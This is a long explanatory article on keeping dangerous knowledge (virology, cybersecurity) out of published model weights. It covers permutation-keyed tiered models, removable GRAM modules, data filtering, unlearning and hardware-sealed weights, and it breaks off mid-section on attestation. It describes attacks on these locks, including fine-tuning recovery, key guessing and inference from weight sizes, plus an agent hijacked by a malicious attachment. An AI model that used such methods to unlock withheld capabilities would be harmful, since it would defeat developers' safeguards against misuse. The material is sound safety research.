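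Suppose neuron A is in a model's first layer and neuron B is in its second. A doubles the number it receives by adding a copy of it. B subtracts 4 from the number it receives, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds the result to the number it received. A turns an input of 3 into 6, and B then adds 2, giving 8. If the neurons swap places, B comes first and adds nothing, because 3 − 4 is negative. A then turns 3 into 6. The output has changed from 8 to 6, although both neurons have the same weights. Swapping them again restores the original model.

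A real key is a long list of such swaps. Each one exchanges two neurons or two attention heads from different layers. Attention heads let a model draw on earlier words while it processes the current one. In a timing test on a model with 180 million weights, the key contained 878 neuron swaps and 2 head swaps, and applying it took about a thousandth of a second.

A developer can't simply pick a key for a finished model, because the layers of a trained model depend on each other. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer has to choose the key first and then train the model to work in both arrangements.

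### Training both arrangements

θ denotes all the model's weights. A configuration C turns θ into C(θ), which contains the same values, possibly in different places. The public configuration, C_pub, moves nothing, so C_pub(θ) = θ. The key K defines the keyed configuration, C_K, which moves only a chosen subset of the weights, S. In the main experiments, S was about 5% of the weights. S̄ denotes all the other weights.

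Pretraining uses public text. At each step, the model predicts the next token in both configurations. Let L_pub be the prediction error in the public configuration and L_K the error in the keyed one. The gradient ∇L gives the change in the error L for a small change in each weight, and training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The two groups of weights follow different gradients:

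S follows ∇L_K

S̄ follows λ₁∇L_pub + λ₂∇L_K

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each configuration influences the shared weights. El Feghali and colleagues set both to 0.5.

Training the public configuration therefore never changes S. The configuration can reduce its error only by relying on S̄, so it learns to depend less on the weights that the key will move. This helps in the second stage, when the developer changes S to add the private material but wants the public model to stay the same.

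In that second stage, private fine-tuning, the developer freezes S̄ and trains only S, using the loss

L = L_priv + β × KL(P ∥ Q)

L_priv is the keyed model's error on the private text. P is the set of probabilities that the public model gave to possible next tokens before this stage, and Q is the set it gives now. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has drifted from P:

KL(P ∥ Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × ln(P(t)/Q(t))

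KL is zero if the public model's predictions haven't changed. Suppose the model used to give one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and now gives them 0.6 and 0.4. KL is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes this drift. A higher β protects the public model better but limits how much the keyed model can learn. The main experiments used β = 0.1, along with a small penalty on the size of the weights in S.

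| Stage | Weights the key moves (S) | All other weights (S̄) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on public text | Learn only from the keyed configuration's errors | Learn from both configurations' errors |
| Fine-tuning on private text | Learn the private text through the keyed configuration, with a penalty for changing the public model | Stay frozen |

Both configurations learn from the public training text. A developer that wanted to lock advanced virology would first have to remove it from the pretraining data and then add it back during private fine-tuning. If the filter missed a good textbook, the public configuration would learn its contents, and the key would not restrict access to them.

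### Spanish, instructions and invented people

El Feghali and colleagues trained TLMs with 180 million and 650 million weights on English web pages. Models this small have no dangerous abilities to lock, so the researchers locked three harmless ones.

The researchers taught Spanish to the keyed configuration of the larger model, using 4 billion tokens of text. Its error on Spanish fell steadily and its error on English stayed stable, while the public configuration showed no improvement on Spanish. When given the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", the public configuration produced fragments of the word "español". The keyed configuration continued in fluent Spanish with "one of the cities in the province of Madrid", which is grammatical but doesn't name the capital. Training on Portuguese gave a similar result.

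The second skill was following instructions. Another AI model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers to a standard set of requests. The keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50% to above 85% within 500 training steps, while the public configuration's fell to about 15%. The two figures add up to roughly 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the configurations with each other. If so, the keyed model usually beat a model that had never learned to follow instructions, which is a low standard but still good evidence of separation between the two configurations.

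The strictest test used 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. A typical biography described Alice, a 42-year-old doctor who enjoyed swimming and earned $83,472. The researchers wrote each biography's four statements in all 24 possible orders, so that the model could not rely on sentence order, and trained the smaller TLM on the resulting 9,600 texts. They then gave it three of the four statements and asked for the missing detail. The keyed configuration reached perfect recall, while the public configuration scored zero throughout.

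These results show that one set of weights can behave as two models, but the method may not work at a useful size. DeepSeek-R1, which the Bonn hospital runs, is about a thousand times the size of the larger TLM. In a model that size, the two configurations might interfere with each other in ways that don't appear in a small one.

### What the second model costs

Training in both configurations at every step roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining, but the keyed configuration needs much less training. If the developer trains it only at every f-th step, the extra computation is about 100/f per cent. Training it at every twentieth step adds 5 per cent, and the keyed model is nearly as good as one trained at every step. The public model performs equally well either way.

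The public model also learns a little more slowly than an ordinary model because it can't adjust all of its weights. The 180-million-weight TLM needed about 6% more training steps to reach the same error on English text. Together, the two increases come to about 11% more computation (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11). This is modest for a small model, but it would add about $11 million to a $100 million training run if the percentages hold at that scale, which nobody has checked.

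The key is tiny because it lists positions and contains no weights. El Feghali and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common type of adapter. For the smaller TLM, an adapter 1% the size of the model learned Spanish about as well as the keyed configuration.

| Model size (weights) | Key, in its most compact form | Adapter with 1% as many weights |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 5.85 KiB | 3 MiB |
| 650 million | 12.71 KiB | 11 MiB |
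| 100 billion | 265.58 KiB | 1.9 GiB |

The key sizes are theoretical minimums, and the last row is a calculation for a model that nobody has trained. But even a key several times larger would fit in an email, so it would be as easy to send to anyone else as to an authorised laboratory.

To switch between configurations, the current software rewrites the selected weights, which takes only about 41 milliseconds for a 30-billion-weight model. But a hospital that wanted doctors to use the keyed model and receptionists the public one would have to switch back and forth or run two copies. El Feghali and colleagues suggest leaving the weights in place and having the software look up each block's position, so that one copy could serve both groups at once, but they haven't built this.

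### Three keys in a hierarchy

A TLM can have more than one private tier. Each key moves a separate set of weights, and the tiers are cumulative, so a person at tier 3 applies keys 1, 2 and 3. During pretraining, the keyed configurations take turns being trained alongside the public one. The developer then fine-tunes the tiers in order. A further KL penalty preserves what earlier tiers have learned by comparing each one's outputs on its own private text with those of a saved copy.

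El Feghali and colleagues built a three-tier version of the smaller model and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Each tier learned its language and kept those of the tiers below. The public model's error on English varied by less than 0.005, compared with a difference of about 0.34 between the two model sizes.

A hierarchy suits organisations where higher clearance includes everything below it, but it suits dual-use science less well. A virologist might need the biology tier but not the cybersecurity tier. If cybersecurity were the first tier and biology the second, the virologist would get both, which violates the principle of least privilege. Because the keys move separate weights, a developer might be able to train the model to accept any combination of keys, but each combination would need its own share of the training.

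### Attacks on the lock

An attacker who has some of the private data could train on it to try to bring out the rest. This works well against password locks. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good demonstration to break a lock on tasks with long answers. In a toy experiment, they also broke locks that they had trained in from the beginning, though this took two to four times as much data as breaking locks added afterwards.

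El Feghali and colleagues tried this attack without the key. They trained the public configuration on 200 of the 400 biographies and tested it on the other 200. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary model and with a TLM that had not yet learned any biographies. All three memorised the 200 training biographies within a few passes. None produced any of the held-out facts, even after 100 passes, so the TLM that had stored those facts gave the attacker no more help than a model that had never seen them.

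The researchers also tested an attacker who knows part of the key. They applied random subsets of the correct swaps, with 100 trials for each subset size, and accuracy stayed near zero until the subset included more than 90% of the swaps. This makes the key much harder to guess, because an attacker who finds a correct swap sees no improvement in the model's answers.

The weights do reveal some information about the key, however, because many of the neurons it moves have unusually small weights after private fine-tuning. An attack that was told how many neurons to pick, and picked those with the smallest weights, was right about 54% of the time for the model with the biographies. The penalty on the size of the weights in S may be part of the cause, since the same attack was right only 33% of the time for the three-tier model, which did not use that penalty.

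An attacker who knows which neurons move must still work out which ones trade places. A key takes at least 5.85 KiB to write down, so there are about 2^48,000 possible keys. A large number of keys is a poor guarantee of security on its own. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but hobbyists can break it by hand because each substitute appears as often as the letter it replaces.

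The keyed configuration also predicts ordinary English well, so an attacker without private data could search for the key by trying swaps and keeping those that improve the predictions. It is unclear whether single swaps would improve them enough to guide this search. The partial-key test measured whether the model got biographies right, and a finer measure might rise well before the first correct answer. An attacker might also look for neurons whose weights seem out of place in their current layer, since S learned its role in a different arrangement.

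El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test structured searches for the key, analysis of the model's internal activity or combinations of attacks, and that they offer no cryptographic proof. The evidence for a TLM's security comes from three experiments, whereas a well-studied cipher has a precise account of the problem an attacker would have to solve and a long record of failed attempts to solve it. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that protections based on secret triggers should count as insecure until rigorous tests support them. That is a sensible standard for a model that anyone can download and study for years.

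*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) warns that an attacker who inspects a model can easily undo simple defences that exploit symmetries in the weights. Swapping two neurons within a layer is one such symmetry, because the layer adds up the same contributions in either order. A TLM's swaps cross layers and change the output, so they don't have this weakness. But an attacker who studies a TLM's design might find a different shortcut, and the three experiments covered few of the possibilities.

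### Facts and skills

The biographies are unusually favourable to the defender. Knowing Alice's salary doesn't help an attacker guess Bob's, so an attacker who has half the facts can't infer the rest and has to extract them from the weights. With a skill such as Spanish, however, someone who sees enough examples can learn to write sentences that appeared in none of them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a similar test for unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. They retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost and checked whether it also recovered other, unrelated ones. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. For invented birthdays added by fine-tuning, it recovered less than 35% with two of the three unlearning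 methods. The test can therefore make a defence look stronger when the facts came from fine-tuning, as the TLM biographies did. Deeb and Roger also caution that the test may miss facts hidden in separate parts of a model, and that it doesn't cover skills such as coding, which are hard to divide into unrelated pieces.

The facts are still in a TLM's weights, because the key retrieves them. The zero score on held-out biographies shows that one attack failed, but a better one might succeed. The test was also demanding, because the model had to produce the exact answer. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained a model to refuse 159 geography questions. It refused all of them, but when they asked it about a list of possible answers one at a time, it favoured the right answer about 91% of the time, provided the list included it. An attacker could try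 something similar on a TLM's public configuration, for instance by comparing the probabilities it assigns to several possible salaries for Alice.

Proud and Fram also tried to remove a skill. They edited Qwen3-8B until it lost more than half of its ability to write Perl, while largely preserving its ability in other programming languages. In all five successful runs, training on eight examples restored at least half of what the model had lost. Their edits worked quite differently from a TLM's key, so the figure doesn't apply to TLMs. But the result suggests that tests on isolated facts are a poor guide to how well a lock on a skill will hold.

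An attacker could ignore the lock on both skills in El Feghali and colleagues' experiments, because Spanish web pages and the instruction-following examples are public and anyone could train the public configuration on them. The locked skill is leaking if a TLM that has secretly learned Spanish relearns it faster than a TLM that never learned it picks it up. If it is no faster, the lock works as well as leaving the skill out, and the attacker has to supply all the data and computing power. El Feghali and colleagues made this comparison for the biographies but not for either skill.

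So a TLM looks most promising for private facts that outsiders can't get elsewhere, such as licensed data or unpublished measurements. If it protects a dangerous skill, an attacker needs at most the effort of teaching a model that skill from scratch. Proud and Fram point out that an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model, so no defence in the weights makes recovery impossible.

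### When the key leaks

Suppose a developer publishes a TLM whose private tier covers advanced virology and gives the key to 50 laboratories. A year later, a researcher at one of them copies the key into a shared folder by mistake, and a stranger posts it online.

The leaked key unlocks every copy of the model, including those downloaded a year earlier. The developer can't tell which laboratory leaked it, because they all had the same key. Giving each laboratory its own key would require a separate set of movable weights for each key. If each set took up 5% of the model's weights, 20 keys would use all of them and leave none for the public version to rely on.

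Replacing the key means replacing the weights. The developer can't choose a new list of swaps for the existing model, for the same reason that it can't lock an ordinary one. When El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary model under a key that it had not encountered in pretraining, its performance recovered only partially. The safe course is to pretrain a new model with a new key. For the 650-million-weight model, pretraining took about three and a half days on eight data-centre graphics processors, and the Spanish fine-tuning took another ten hours. For a leading model, replacing the key would mean repeating a training run that took months.

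A developer might prepare for this by pretraining the model with a spare key that it gives to nobody. After a leak, it could return to the pretrained weights and teach the private material to the spare tier, without repeating the expensive pretraining. Nobody has tried this, but the three-tier experiment suggests that it could work.

Even then, the leaked key would still unlock the old weights, so replacing the model would be worthwhile mainly if the new one contained important knowledge that the old one lacked.

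On its page for *TLM-70M*, one of its later models, the research group McGill-NLP provides the key in the same folder as the weights. This is reasonable for an experimental model, since it lets other researchers test both configurations. It also means that anyone can download the model, apply the key file and get the keyed version, just as they could if the key had leaked.

Honest operators could also have trouble with keys. If a hospital fine-tuned the public version on its own radiology reports and later received the key, the swaps would move weights that fine-tuning had changed. The keyed model might then work less well or not at all. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that earlier locks degrade when people fine-tune a model after its release, but El Feghali and colleagues did not test whether theirs does.

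### A permission that can only widen

A TLM lets a developer choose who gets the key, an option that ordinary open weights don't offer, and the developer can make that choice long after publishing the weights. For example, it could release the weights in January, give the key to five laboratories in March, and wait for the results of safety tests before deciding whether to approve more.

The developer could not revoke access from the five laboratories. The key has no expiry date and needs no connection to the developer, so it keeps working even if its holder is charged with a crime. An abrupt change in how a laboratory used the model would be a risk signal, but only the laboratory could notice it and stop applying the key.

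The tiers are equally rigid, because the developer decides during training which material is private. If the public configuration later turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody expected, the developer cannot move that ability behind the key in copies already released.

A simpler way to give a few people an extra ability is to publish an ordinary model and send them an adapter. El Feghali and colleagues object that adapters are much larger than keys, complicate the running of a service, and keep some of the weights from researchers who might want to study them. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, since researchers without the key can't run the keyed configuration either. An adapter also has a considerable advantage over a key, because the private ability is not in the published files and nobody can extract it by analysing them. If the adapter leaks, the damage is as bad as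 with a leaked key.

Saving each laboratory a few gigabytes seems a poor reason to give everyone a locked copy of a truly dangerous ability. A developer could instead keep the ability out of the published files, either in an adapter or in separate modules like those in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026).

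## GRAM: removable modules for sensitive subjects

A developer that does not want to publish a model's knowledge of virology can remove virology texts from the training data, but then nobody, including vaccine researchers, gets a model that knows the subject. In July 2026, researchers at the consulting company AE Studio, working with two at Anthropic, described a way to train a single model that can run with or without such knowledge. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), steers what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate group of extra weights, called a module. The developer can switch a module off, or delete it before publishing the rest of the model.

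Roland and colleagues judge GRAM by whether a model without its virology module behaves like one trained without any virology texts. GRAM therefore has to match data filtering, which removes a subject's texts before training.

### What data filtering achieves

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without texts on dual-use biology. Their filter searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and more than 90% of documents passed. The strictest version discarded the rest, including some harmless biology. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents during the last stage of training. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. On the harder of two tests of weapons-relevant biology, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their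 scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. The models resisted for 10,000 training steps, and the UK AI Security Institute bases its reported tenfold advantage for filtering on this result. The attack was still small, taking 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble getting the text than the computing power, because the collection that supplied their documents cost over $200,000 to make. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, so a hospital that retrains such a model on its own reports probably wouldn't undo the filtering by accident.

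*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, especially those of viruses that infect humans, and largely preserved performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on sequences from the missing viral families restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to publish weights. That reason is weak for a biological tool if an attacker can obtain the missing sequences.

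Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Studies reviewed by Casper and colleagues suggest that removing a whole scientific field can have a lasting effect, while removing a narrow topic or examples of toxic behaviour does not. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because a model needs exact facts to explain a laboratory method, and these come from a small share of the documents, whereas it needs no particular knowledge to be abusive.

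Even when filtering works, it gives each model one fixed set of abilities, or capability profile. A developer that wanted a general model and four others, each with one sensitive subject added, would have to train five models.

### How the modules learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the idea behind GRAM in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. With gradient routing, the developer decides which weights each kind of text may change. The model can still use its other weights to make predictions about that text, but the text doesn't change them.

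In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used this to set aside some neurons and attention heads for one sensitive subject, which they erased after training. GRAM adds a module for each of several subjects and lets the developer choose which ones to keep after training.

A GRAM module consists of extra neurons in every layer of the model. In each layer, the ordinary neurons form the core, which is always on, and the layer's output is

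h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the layer, E₁ is the core's calculation, and E₂ to E_N are the modules' calculations. Each m is a switch set to 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. Suppose that, for one number in the list, the core gives 5, the virology module 2 and the cybersecurity module 1. The output is 5 + 2 = 7 with only the virology module on, and 5 with both modules off.

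Each training batch contains either general text or text on one sensitive subject. The batch's label determines which parts of the model predict the text and which parts learn from it.

| Batch | Parts that predict the text | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core; with probability p_cr, also one module chosen at random | Every part that took part in the prediction |
| Text on a sensitive subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always; the core with probability p_as |

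The auxiliary spread, p_as, controls how strictly training confines a subject to its module. It ranges from 0, where virology texts never change the core, to 1, where they always do. These changes help the core learn biology but can also teach it what the developer wanted to isolate. The core robustness, p_cr, helps the core work both with and without a module. The auxiliary factor, p_af, controls how often training uses texts on each sensitive subject. Because these texts are rare, a developer may want to use them more often than their share of the data would suggest. Training then uses less general text, which keeps total compute the same.

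### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure knowledge of a subject by how well a model predicts text about it. They compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to predict the text as well as the model being compared.

To calculate it, they record the baseline's prediction error on the subject throughout training and fit a curve

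L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants that describe the curve. They then run the curve backwards to find how many steps correspond to a given error:

compute ratio = (steps matching the tested model's error) / (steps matching the baseline's final error)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its error on virology follows the curve with A = 30, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.25. Its final error is 30/10,000^0.25 = 3.0. A GRAM model with its virology module switched off has an error of 3.6. The baseline reached that error after (30/3.6)⁴ steps, or about 4,800, so the GRAM model's compute ratio is 4,800/10,000 = 0.48. With the module on, the model might have an error of 3.0, which gives a ratio of 1. A model that predicts virology better than the baseline has a ratio above 1.

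A ratio of 0.48 means that the model still predicts virology papers about as well as the baseline did nearly halfway through training. Much of any paper is ordinary English and general science, which the core learns from other texts. Roland and colleagues also point out that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects removed from them, even when their ratios are lower.

### Children's stories with a topic missing

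The smallest experiment used two million computer-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules: alien encounters, deadlines, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Stories on the other 44 topics formed the general data. They trained a GRAM model with 26 million weights and tested five capability profiles, one with all the modules off and four with a single module on. For comparison, they trained five separate models on filtered data.

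One test story began with a boy named Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, the GRAM model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard, but with the module off, it had Samuel look out of the window and see tiny robots working in the fields.

The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers first fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic.

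| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scored within about 0.02 of data filtering in every column, and it needed one training run instead of five. Fine-tuning raised GRAM's score on the removed topics by 0.09, but it did the same for models that had never seen those topics, so the increase seems to reflect new learning more than recovering hidden knowledge. The adapters scored low on removed topics, but the underlying model was also worse at general stories, which makes those low scores less impressive.

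Roland and colleagues varied the probability settings in the same experiment. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased the score on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also increased the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer that wants stricter isolation therefore has to accept a model that is somewhat weaker on retained topics.

The other setting, p_cr, matters a lot for anyone who plans to publish the core alone. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but only 0.87 with a module on. With p_cr at 1, the core depended on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them. Moderate values avoided both problems.

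### Unlearning after training

If a developer discovers a dangerous ability only after training has finished, unlearning takes far less compute than training a new model. MaxEnt, for example, trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in texts on the unwanted subject, while preserving its performance on everything else.

The results on children's stories show the weakness of this approach. After MaxEnt, a small amount of fine-tuning restored performance on the removed topics almost to the baseline's level. The knowledge was still in the weights, and the model had only learned not to use it.

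Shilov and colleagues found a similar gap with real text. They tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, then counted how many tokens of biology it needed to catch up with an ordinary model. It needed 13 million after RMU, a popular unlearning method, and 92 million after gradient routing, about the same as after data filtering. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

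Unlearning could still make a hosted model safer, because its users cannot fine-tune it freely. It is a poor reason to publish the weights.

### Four real subjects

Roland and colleagues' main experiment used an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code, such as a company's private software. They trained the model on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, ordinary code and general scientific papers. Each sensitive subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The researchers included general papers in the core's data so that a module would learn its subject and not merely the format of a scientific article.

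With its module on, the GRAM model scored about 0.98 on virology. With the modules off, it did about as badly on the removed subjects as models that had never trained on them, and its general performance stayed close to the baseline's. Switching off a module mainly made the model worse at predicting specialised words. In a sentence about the herpes virus, for example, it became worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral", but hardly changed on ordinary words.

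The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 512 passages (about half a million tokens) from each removed subject, equal to 1.3% of the corresponding module's training data. They repeated the passages up to 200 times and kept the best result for the attacker. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as data filtering and adapters did, while the same attack reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

This is good evidence of protection against a casual attacker. A determined attacker could use much more text, and O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with a larger budget to recover part of a removed subject, even from a model trained on filtered data.

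Adapters matched GRAM on most of these measures but fell behind when the researchers switched on all four subjects at once. GRAM's virology score held steady, while the model with four adapters got worse at everything. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 profiles, and a developer could serve all of them from one GRAM model. The published comparison covers only one module and all four, so applying its results to pairs and triples is a modest extrapolation. Modules can also be partly on. As the researchers gradually raised a module's switch from 0 to 1, performance on its subject improved smoothly and general performance did not change.

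### Missing labels and larger models

Real training data rarely comes with reliable labels, and a filter can remove only what somebody has identified. To simulate this, Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data for a model with 400 million weights. The filtering and adapter methods treated the unlabelled texts as general data, so the core learned whatever virology they contained. GRAM switched on every module for these texts and let every part of the model learn from them.

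| Method, with half the labels missing | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Adapters also scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module has specialised in virology, it absorbs most of what the model learns from other virology texts, even unlabelled ones. Shilov and colleagues had seen a similar effect in smaller models and found that less knowledge leaked into the other weights as the models grew.

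This is GRAM's strongest advantage over filtering, but the test was easier than real conditions. The researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text consistently, such as a dangerous method described in unusual terms or in another language. If no text of a given kind is labelled, the module may not absorb it.

The largest experiment trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on removed subjects and regained less when the researchers fine-tuned them. At 5 billion weights, the model scored unexpectedly high on virology with the virology module on. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how their software combined updates at that size, and they do not treat it as an improvement.

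Larger models' greater resistance to fine-tuning is partly a result of the test's design. The attack used half a million tokens per subject at every model size. That was about a fifth of the text on the subject that the smallest baseline model was trained on, but only about 0.2% for the largest. The experiment shows that an attacker needs more text to attack a larger model as effectively. It does not show whether recovery would become harder if the attack text grew in proportion to the training text.

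Five billion weights is also small by current standards, and none of these models had gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether that training would preserve or weaken the separation. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

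### Whether cybersecurity is harder to separate than virology

Dangerous knowledge is plausibly harder to separate from useful knowledge in cybersecurity than in virology. Much of the dangerous knowledge in virology consists of specialised facts about particular viruses and laboratory methods, which a model doesn't need for writing letters or software. But finding a flaw in a program requires a close understanding of how programs work, and so does writing a good one. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also damaging defensive cybersecurity.

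In the GRAM experiment, the cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the core was trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. If a much larger model had the same division, deleting the module would leave it with a poor knowledge of the security literature, but it would still be skilled at programming. It might still find a flaw by reading the code carefully.

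The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because it measured how well the models predicted papers, and the models, with 800 million weights, were far too small to carry out a serious attack. A low compute ratio on cybersecurity papers is therefore weak evidence that a model can't hack.

Virology is also hard to separate from neighboring subjects. When Shilov and colleagues strictly filtered biology out of Wikipedia, they removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. The evidence supports more confidence in a virology module than in a cybersecurity module, but nobody has compared the two directly.

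### Publishing the core

Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dual-use modules before distributing a model's weights. AE Studio's promotional newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, backs a plan to build the world's most capable open-weight model in the United States, with its dangerous abilities removed this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more cautious in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), listing modular training among methods that may make open-weight models safer.

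For hosted models, Roland and colleagues propose that the provider switch on modules only in authorised deployments. Publishing the core and then sending modules to approved users would combine these two ideas. This combination is inferred from their work, and they do not propose it.

A developer could publish a core and keep back modules for virology and cybersecurity. A vaccine laboratory that shows a biosafety certificate would receive the virology module as a file and add it to the core it has already downloaded. In the largest model tested, each module had about 350 million weights, which would take up about 700 megabytes. The laboratory would not get the cybersecurity module, which it does not need, so this arrangement follows the principle of least privilege more closely than a hierarchy of keys would.

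Unlike the private knowledge in a Tiered Language Model, the withheld modules are absent from the published files, so an attacker who studies the core can find only what the core has learned.

That may be more than the word "withheld" suggests. The experiment on the four real subjects used a p_as of 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also changed the core. A developer planning an open release could set p_as to 0 and accept a weaker model. The developer could also train the core on filtered data and add the sensitive subjects afterwards with adapters, which performed about as well when the labels were complete. The choice depends largely on how much the developer trusts its labels.

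Modules can also protect the operator. The hypothetical hospital could run its email agent without a cybersecurity module, even if its security team had one. If a malicious attachment hijacked the agent, the attacker would have less cybersecurity skill to exploit. The attachment could not turn the module on, as long as only the hospital's administrators were able to do so.

### How an outsider could replace a missing module

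Someone who downloads the core can teach it the missing subject. The virology module in the experiment was trained on papers from Europe PMC, a free online archive, so an attacker could fine-tune the core on the same papers. As with a Tiered Language Model, this is much harder if outsiders can't get the training material.

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt, as the earlier experiment with biology texts showed. O'Brien and colleagues found that a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made their models worse at using such texts. None of their defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

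A reader of the LessWrong version of Roland and colleagues' summary asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that removal still helps, because the model needs extra computing to read and reason through the material, and because the developer of a closed model can watch for someone feeding it large amounts of virology. Only the first reason applies to a published core, since the developer never sees the prompts.

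### What the developer can change later

A developer can hand out a module, like a key, long after publishing the core. It could also publish the module for everyone once a vaccine or software fix has made the knowledge less dangerous. This is an advantage over data filtering, which requires training the model on a subject to add it later. But like a key issued late, the module may work less well if a hospital has fine-tuned its copy of the core in the meantime.

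Once a laboratory has a module, it can copy the file, so the developer cannot take the module back. The same is true of a key. The developer also cannot remove an unexpected ability from copies of the core that people already have. It could still trace a leaked module by giving each laboratory a slightly different version. A shared key could not be traced this way because every laboratory would hold the same one.

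A developer that wants to be able to revoke access could publish the core and host the complete model on its own servers. Approved virologists would log in to use the virology module, and the developer could switch it off for anyone who showed signs of misusing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for closed models trained on filtered data, in which only trusted users' requests can draw on a database of the missing knowledge. Most people would then have an open-weight model for ordinary work, while the dangerous subjects would stay behind access controls run by the developer. A laboratory that is not allowed to send its data outside would instead need the module on its own machine, in a form that it could run but not copy.

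## Protected hardware: weights the holder can run but not read

A developer can send a customer encrypted weights and release the decryption key only to a protected area of the customer's hardware. The customer runs the model on its own premises but can't read or copy the weights, and the developer can later refuse to supply the key again. A vaccine laboratory could receive its virology module this way.

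A model with all its weights sealed in this way is no longer open-weight, even if anyone can download the encrypted file. It is closer to a hosted model whose server is in the customer's building.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the server's operating system never holds. An administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. Newer graphics processors extend the protection to their own memory and to the link with the main processor.

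Even if the weights are encrypted, a program inside the TEE could decrypt them and write them to an ordinary disk, so the developer needs evidence of which program is running. In attestation, the hardware provides this evidence by measuring the software at launch and signing a report of the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

Suppose the hospital licenses a sealed model. The procedure below follows two NVIDIA guides, *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and *Required Capabilities*.

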